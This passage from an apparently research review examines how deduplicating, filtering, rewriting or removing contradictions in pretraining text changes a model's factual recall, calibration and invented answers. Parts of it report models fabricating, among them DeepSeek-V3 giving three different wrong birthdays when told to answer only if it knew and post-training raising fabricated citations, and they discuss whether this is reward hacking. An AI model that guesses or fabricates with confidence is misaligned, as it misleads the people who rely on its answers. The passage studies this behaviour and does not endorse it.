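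Other teams have had better results from removing more duplicates. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that deleting repeated passages from FineWeb improved a model's average score when the number of training tokens was held at 350 billion. *Primus* (2025) comes closer to testing factual knowledge, using cybersecurity text. The researchers removed duplicates to reduce 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion, then drew a sample of 0.23 billion tokens from the original text for comparison. A model trained on the deduplicated text did significantly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity than one trained on the sample. The deduplicated text also contained more varied material, so the model may have done better just because it saw more facts.

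The number of copies of a document can be a useful sign of its quality. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares ways to shrink a corpus. Choosing documents at random worked better than deduplicating first, because pages with many copies were more likely to be chosen and tended to be better. Keeping whole groups of copies worked worst. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that repeating documents according to their original number of copies helped even in languages where deduplication had done little. Both studies measure quality by benchmark scores, so a popular page with a wrong date might count as good.

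### Repetition and the recall of facts

A model usually needs to see a fact several times to learn it. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that models tend to do better on knowledge-intensive benchmarks when their training text mentions the relevant people and things more often, though too much repetition can hurt them. Deduplication could therefore make a true but rarely stated fact harder to recall by removing some of its few mentions, even if nothing in the corpus contradicts it.

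Removing text can also improve recall for reasons unrelated to contradictions. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) argue in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when a corpus contains more facts than a model can store, the model learns fewer than its capacity allows, especially if some facts appear far more often than others. They selected training text to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters then memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people and things as it did with standard training. This matched the result for a model more than ten times its size trained on the full dataset.

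The selection used only the model's training loss, not whether the facts were true. So if deleting one side of each contradiction improved a small model's recall, part of the gain could come from giving the model less to memorise.

### Filters for educational text

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a simple classifier to imitate the scores. They kept only pages that scored at least 3, which removed 91% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

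They then trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each set. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic and professional subjects, rose from 33% to 37%. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. Both benchmarks test both knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better recall of facts.

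Cleaner facts are probably not the main reason for these gains. The scoring instructions give points for educational relevance, coherence and clear writing, but never mention accuracy. The filter also changed the mix of topics, favouring education and history over business, entertainment and travel. The effect is visible in how well each model predicts Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

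| Wikipedia subject | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Natural and physical sciences | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| History and events | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Visual arts | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |

The model trained on educational pages got better at subjects that appear in exams and worse at sport and entertainment. A model that predicts articles about films badly has probably learned less about films, although perplexity doesn't measure recall of particular facts. A filter could raise MMLU scores while removing many rare facts that MMLU doesn't test.

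*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering is valuable mainly because it discards bad data at scale, and recommends against training on only a tiny set of the best pages. Bad data here means text that is of little use for training, which is different from false text.

### Junk is easier to ignore than a false date

With enough computing power, filtering may not be necessary. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half of the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample after many passes over it.

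This comparison was deliberately unequal because it was meant to test whether the discarded text contained anything useful. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection this way would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, and a model can get better at that by learning popular falsehoods.

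Mohri and colleagues then added junk text on purpose and found that large models coped well with random strings of letters and even benefited from extra web pages with the words shuffled. They suggest that a large enough model can keep good and bad text separate. But the benefit of the shuffled pages disappeared when they measured only the first token of each document, where the model has no earlier text to identify which kind it is reading.

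Contradictions resemble that first token because a short question such as "When was the painter born?" doesn't indicate whether the model should answer 1902, as some pages do, or 1904, as others do. Mohri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect models to be robust to irrelevant text, but to learn the wrong capital from enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen."

They argue that such text is fairly rare, based on a small search of Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions. GPT-5 mini judged whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer:

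| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Refuting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

In the three science subjects, 6–8% of the pages that took a side refuted the correct answer. If models matched these frequencies, removing every refuting page would correct roughly that share of sampled answers, but far fewer of the most probable answers. The averages could hide some questions on which most pages are wrong. Exam questions also cover well-known facts, so the search gives little idea of how often web pages disagree about lesser-known subjects, such as a minor painter.

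### Rewriting pages with a language model

Another option is to have a language model improve poor pages instead of discarding them. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B identify each page's purpose and write a better version. They kept the 10% of rewritten pages that a classifier rated highest and mixed them with the best 10% of the original pages. About 82% of the rewritten pages in the mix came from originals that the filter would have discarded.

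Adding rewritten pages raised the MMLU accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 32.6% to 44.7%. Its average over 22 tasks rose only from 42.0 to 44.5, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Doubling the supply of filtered web text instead gave 35.6% on MMLU and an average of 42.5, so the benefit did not come only from having more text. Training on rewritten pages alone gave a lower average than training on original pages at both sizes the researchers tried.

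Nguyen and colleagues also report that adding the rewritten pages improved truthfulness and world knowledge. They measured truthfulness with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the test of common misconceptions. This is the most encouraging result for rewriting, but it has several possible explanations. The rewriter was a much larger model that had been through post-training, which tends to reduce common misconceptions. It could have corrected false pages, added true facts of its own or explained things more clearly.

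Comparisons with other kinds of rewriting show how much format can matter. These results are for models with 3 billion parameters, and guessing on MMLU would score 25%:

| Training text | MMLU | Average of 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 25.1% | 36.2 |
| Web pages and improved versions | 28.5% | 36.4 |
| Web pages and Wikipedia-style rewording | 25.8% | 36.0 |
| Web pages followed by questions and answers | 38.0% | 36.3 |

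The largest gain on MMLU came from adding questions and answers about information already in the pages, a format that Nguyen and colleagues suggest resembles the test. The web pages for that result came from a different selection, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a higher MMLU score after rewriting is poor evidence that the rewriter made the corpus more accurate.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. When the original page was short or disorganised, Llama often wrote much of the content itself. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could add false statements and leave checking for them to future work. About 18% of the rewritten pages also appeared in the training text in their original form, so if Llama changed a date on one of them, the rewritten page contradicted the original.

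*RePro* (2025) describes a rewriter trained to stay faithful to the original page. Models did substantially worse when the researchers left out the rewards for faithfulness, so keeping the original content seems to matter. But a faithful rewriter will also preserve errors, such as a wrong birth year. Resolving a contradiction between pages means changing what at least one of them says, and xAI's plan for Grok would require this.

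### A test that would isolate contradictions

A direct test would need to separate the effect of removing contradictions from the effects of all these other changes. It could build on *Hubble* (2025), which inserted biographies, some in several paraphrased versions, into 100 billion tokens of training text for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The test could insert ten documents about each of many invented people, make some of the documents disagree, and keep an answer key that the cleaning method has no access to.

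A researcher who invents the people knows every contradiction in advance. As Semnani and colleagues point out, showing that a fact is consistent with a real corpus means checking that nothing in it disagrees. The drawback of inventing people is that the researcher also has to decide what in the text distinguishes true claims from false ones. For instance, true birth years might match the ages given in other documents, or appear more often in careful sources. The majority version should be false for some people, and documents should copy some errors from each other.

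For a painter with seven documents giving 1902 and three giving 1904, the training sets could be:

| Training set | Documents giving 1902 | Documents giving 1904 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 3 |
| Less common year deleted | 7 | 0 |
| Three documents deleted at random | about 5 | about 2 |
| Less common year rewritten as 1902 | 10 | 0 |
| Same three documents reworded, year unchanged | 7 | 3 |
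| False year deleted using the answer key | 7 or 0 | 0 or 3 |

Unrelated text would replace anything deleted, so every model would train on the same number of tokens. The second set should be compared with the third, since both contain seven documents about the painter, and the fourth with the fifth, since a language model has rewritten three documents in each. The last set shows the most that deletion could achieve. Other cleaning methods, such as truth discovery, could replace the majority rule. The counts also give an exact baseline for a model that only matches frequencies, as in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

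Cleaning a small random sample of the web would be a poor substitute, because the sample would contain almost no contradictions to remove. Penedo and colleagues showed this effect with duplicates. They simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appeared 100 times, and found that a random sample of 1 billion tokens contained almost no repeats. Similarly, if two pages contradict each other, a random 1% sample of pages will include both about once in 10,000 tries.

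The researchers should also report rare and common facts separately. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) finds that models trained on the same text do about equally well on common facts but differ on rare ones. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) is a good model for this part of the design. Its deduplication test used the same number of words for each version of a medical corpus, ran three random seeds, and sorted disease names into rare, common and unseen before training began.

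If about 60% of answers are correct, roughly 10,000 facts per training set would be enough to detect a 2-percentage-point difference about four times in five, ignoring variation between training runs. The researchers should score both sampled answers and most probable answers, since deleting the less common year may improve only the sampled ones. They should also test how the models respond to true and false statements in a prompt, because Kim and colleagues found that training on perfectly consistent text can make a model too likely to treat statements in its prompt as true.

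## What cleaning does to confidence and to invented answers

Deleting the less common side of a contradiction can make a model more confident without making its answers more accurate. We can use two standard scores to work out when this helps and when it hurts.

### Two ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. A researcher sorts a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, such as all those between 60% and 70%. For each group, the researcher finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

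ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be of little use. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day. These forecasts are calibrated but don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

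The Brier score also accounts for this. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is always certain and always right scores 0, one that is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one that gives every answer a confidence of 50% scores 0.25.

### When majority cleaning pays

Imagine a training set with 100 contradictions, each with seven documents on one side and three on the other. If the model's confidence matches those shares and it always gives its most probable answer, each right answer adds (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, to the Brier total, and each wrong one adds 0.7², or 0.49. If a developer deletes the minority side, the model's confidence rises to nearly 1, so each right answer adds almost nothing and each wrong one adds almost 1.

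| Majority side is right | Corpus | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 times | Original | 70% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 70 times | Cleaned | 70% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90 times | Original | 90% | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 90 times | Cleaned | 90% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The break-even point follows from the same arithmetic. Let p be the majority's share of the documents and q the proportion of contradictions on which the majority is right. The Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² before cleaning and 1 − q afterwards, so cleaning improves it if:

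1 − q < q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Moving the last term to the left and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives (1 − q)(1 + p) < q(1 − p), which simplifies to:

q > (1 + p)/2

The break-even accuracy is the midpoint between p and 1. Cleaning raises the model's confidence from p to 1, which helps only if its real accuracy is closer to 1 than to p. Expected calibration error (ECE) gives the same break-even point here because every answer has the same confidence.

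The majority has to be right more than 75% of the time when the two sides are almost equal, more than 85% with a seven-to-three split, and more than 95% with a nine-to-one split. On the flight websites described earlier, the most common value was right for only about 65% of disputed items by a rough estimate, below even the lowest of these thresholds.

Cleaning can improve the Brier score but worsen the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The logarithmic score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If the majority is right 90 times out of 100 and cleaning raises the model's confidence to 99%, the logarithmic score worsens slightly, from 0.44 to 0.47, while the Brier score improves.

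A developer who knows that majorities are right 90% of the time could do better by thinning the minority side to a tenth of the documents than by deleting it. The model's confidence would then match its accuracy, and its Brier score would be 0.09 instead of 0.10. Outside evidence can also improve the score by making the model more accurate. If the majority is right 70% of the time, the original corpus gives a Brier score of 0.21, so a method that uses birth records to choose which side to keep must choose correctly more than 79% of the time to improve on it.

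### Does disagreement in the text make a model unsure?

These results depend on the assumption that a model turns a seven-to-three split into a confidence of about 0.7. The best support for this comes from the comparison by Pham and colleagues, in which models trained on conflicting biographies were less certain than models trained without the conflicts. Removing the contradictions therefore removed the added uncertainty, at least when the contradictions were recent and had exactly two sides.

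The evidence from ordinary pretraining is much less clear. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared 2,500 stable facts, 2,495 changing facts and 694 disputed facts. They classed a fact as changing if people had edited its Wikidata entry more than once, and they took the disputed facts from edit wars on controversial Wikipedia pages. They expected models to be less certain about changing and disputed facts because the training text would contain competing answers.

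To test this, they had three models with about 7 billion parameters answer each question ten times. They grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated the semantic entropy, a score that should be higher when a model's answers disagree in substance:

| Model | Stable facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
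| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, models show more internal conflict about changing and disputed facts, but the scores support this only in some cases. Llama 2 was slightly more certain about changing facts than stable ones, and Qwen2 was about equally certain about stable and disputed ones.

The score is also a poor measure of disagreement. It averages the negative logarithm of each group's probability, and any long answer has a low probability because many other wordings are possible. The ordinary entropy of ten answers can't exceed 2.3, so scores of 10 to 19 probably depend largely on the wording of the answers. The models got most of the questions wrong, and a model that hasn't learned a subject may give varied answers even if its training text was consistent.

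*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the study and found no general tendency for changing or disputed facts to have higher semantic entropy. Its figures support the hypothesis slightly more than this suggests. When the models answered without a supporting passage, all three had higher semantic entropy on changing facts than on stable ones, though for Mistral the difference was tiny. But Llama 2's semantic entropy on stable facts was 14% lower than in the original study, a bigger shift than any of the original differences between kinds of fact.

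The categories were unreliable too. Dey and colleagues point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 "changing" facts had only two edits, which could reflect a correction or a synonym. Some of the questions asked who directed a film, which doesn't change. They also tested MuLan, a dataset that sorts facts by the type of relation instead of by edits. On MuLan, models were consistently less confident about changing facts but also much less accurate on them, so it's hard to tell whether competing answers or a lack of knowledge lowered their confidence. On the DynamicQA questions, with confidence measured the same way, the models were slightly *more* confident about the changing facts.

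Contradictions might instead affect how readily a model accepts a correction. Marjanović and colleagues gave the models Wikipedia passages, some altered to contain a wrong answer. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of cases for stable facts and 61% for changing ones. The model's initial uncertainty didn't predict how far the passage would shift its answers. MuLan had found the opposite pattern, that changing facts were easier to update. Dey and colleagues reproduced both results on the original datasets, but neither held consistently across other datasets and model sizes.

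In an overview of this research, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) still describes contradictory training data as a possible cause of uncertainty and calls for new measures of it. That seems about right. Contradictions do cause uncertainty in controlled training, but existing measures are too crude to show how much of a deployed model's uncertainty comes from them.

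### Post-training can erase the benefit first

Even if pretraining gives a model a sensible confidence of 0.7, later training may change it. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 review, suggests one reason is that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences rewards a model for sounding sure.

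The tests by Dey and colleagues include two pairs of models before and after such training. The score below measures how closely a model's answers overlap with the correct ones on MuLan, and the confidence is the probability of the first token of the answer:

| Model | Stable facts: score | Stable facts: confidence | Changing facts: score | Changing facts: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 42.6% | 36% | 17.0% | 18% |
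| Llama 2 Chat | 46.8% | 76% | 27.6% | 62% |
| Falcon | 39.2% | 34% | 12.3% | 17% |
| Falcon Instruct | 36.5% | 46% | 17.2% | 26% |

Before chat training, Llama 2's confidence was close to its score. In the chat version, its confidence on changing facts was 34 points above its score. The comparison is rough, since the score gives credit for partly correct answers and a base model may spread its probability over several ways of starting a sentence. The models are also old. But a gap this large suggests that chat training changed Llama 2's confidence far more than its knowledge.

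This weakens the objection that cleaning destroys useful uncertainty. Suppose post-training has already raised a model's confidence on the seven-to-three contradictions from 0.7 to 0.95, and the majority is right 70 times out of 100. Deleting the minority side would then worsen the model's Brier score by only about 0.03, from 0.27 to 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the pretrained model. To benefit from leaving contradictions in, developers also need post-training that preserves calibration.

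### Invented answers from error-free text

A more basic objection to cleaning is that contradictions may be the wrong target. Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model that is calibrated to its source must produce some false statements even if every sentence it learned from was true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

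A corpus might contain 1,000 sentences, each giving one person's birthday, with 200 of those birthdays appearing only once. A sentence picked at random has a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the other 999 don't contain. The next sentence from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the corpus. This is called the Good-Turing estimate.

A model that imitates the source well has to produce new birthdays about as often as the source does, so about 20% of its sentences will give a birthday it has never seen. It has no way to tell which of these are true. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of the new birthdays will be false. In general:

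share of invented statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

Miscalibration here means how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the source, which is not what ECE measures. A model that only repeated its training sentences would never invent a birthday, but it would give no probability to the 20% of sentences that are new. Its miscalibration would be about 20%, and the formula would allow a false-statement rate of zero.

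Kalai and Vempala use posts about people's lunches as an example. If half of these posts state a fact that appears only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get about half of its own lunch reports wrong. Most academic papers appear in many indexes and bibliographies, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent references. It also gives no reason to expect mistakes in arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule.

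A fact that appears only once has nothing in the corpus to contradict it. Removing contradictions therefore does nothing about these invented answers, and it could even create more facts of this kind. If one page gives the painter's birth year as 1902 and another gives 1904, deleting either page leaves a single statement of the year. (Rewriting one page to match the other would leave two.)

### How far the theorem reaches

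The proof simplifies by assuming that the documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change, that each contains at most one fact, and that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. Its most important assumption is that all the statements missing from the corpus look equally likely to be true. In practice, a model can often predict which of them are more likely. For example, it might have learned that someone eats at the same café every day. Kalai and Vempala accept that such patterns could reduce the number of invented answers.

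The theorem also has no independent standard of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that a "fact" here is any statement that the source might produce. A model trained on Wikipedia invents a statement only if Wikipedia wouldn't contain it, so copying a Wikipedia error doesn't count. If the source gives both 1902 and 1904, both are "facts". The theorem therefore shows that invented errors would remain after perfect cleaning, but not whether copied errors are a bigger problem.

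Das and Srivastava also ask whether a model could avoid inventing things if it were not calibrated. They find that the outcome depends on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training text. Under similar assumptions, a model that produces such statements will almost certainly produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent this.

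Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control completely. They first trained a very simple model, which predicts each item in a list from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented statements rose from about 0% to 50%.

They then fine-tuned four older transformers on invented biographies and tried to make them overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. In the smallest model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut invented statements by about 40%, but the model's calibration got worse and its accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. The best timing depended on the model. In the two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased invented statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

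Overconfidence can therefore reduce invention, but the overconfidence that cleaning causes may not have this effect. The repeated examples were true, and they drew probability away from statements the model had never seen. Deleting the minority side of a contradiction moves probability from one statement in the corpus to another, and there is no obvious reason for this to stop a model from inventing a new one.

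### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that can answer a question with "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. But they argue that such errors are avoidable after pretraining, because a system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent one.

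Kalai and his co-authors blame the persistence of invented answers largely on how developers test models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most tests encourage such guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

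They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model's expected score for answering with confidence c is then c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if c is greater than t.

This kind of test would show the harm that cleaning can do. With a threshold of 75%, a model loses three points for each wrong answer. In the seven-to-three example, a model that is 70% confident should decline all 100 questions and score zero. After cleaning, it would be certain and answer them all. If the majority is right 70 times, the model gains 70 points and loses 90, scoring −20. It scores 60 if the majority is right 90 times, and in that case cleaning has made it more useful.

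*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the explanation based on rewards. It argues that a language model doesn't choose between answering and withholding an answer, because generating text is all it can do. This argument is weak because "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more likely. For example, the model that Becker and colleagues fine-tuned on filtered answers refused to write about half of the people it was asked about.

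A better challenge comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which tested open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. If the models had learned to fabricate because training rewarded it, the increase should have been largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. Naboulsi registered that prediction in advance, and it failed. The models may instead have become better at following instructions, including requests for citations they couldn't supply. Either way, such a large increase after pretraining suggests that cleaning the corpus would leave much of the problem in place.

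### Mistakes that nothing contradicts

A search for contradictions also misses any mistake the whole corpus shares. If all ten documents about the painter give 1902 and the true year is 1904, the model will wrongly give 1902 with certainty, and its Brier score on that question will be 1. Researchers call errors that a model copies from its training text imitative falsehoods. For example, doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid until the 1980s, so older medical textbooks would agree on this, although bacteria cause many ulcers.

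It is hard to know how common such mistakes are. Semnani and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia covers only facts that something else in the encyclopedia contradicts. Finding the other mistakes means checking every claim, even those that look consistent, against evidence from outside the corpus.

Famous misconceptions are usually easier to find, because people write articles correcting them. A web corpus might contain 80 pages that repeat a misconception and 20 that correct it. A cleaning method that keeps the majority view would delete the 20 corrections. A model that had given the true answer about one time in five would then almost never give it, and a second search for contradictions would find none.
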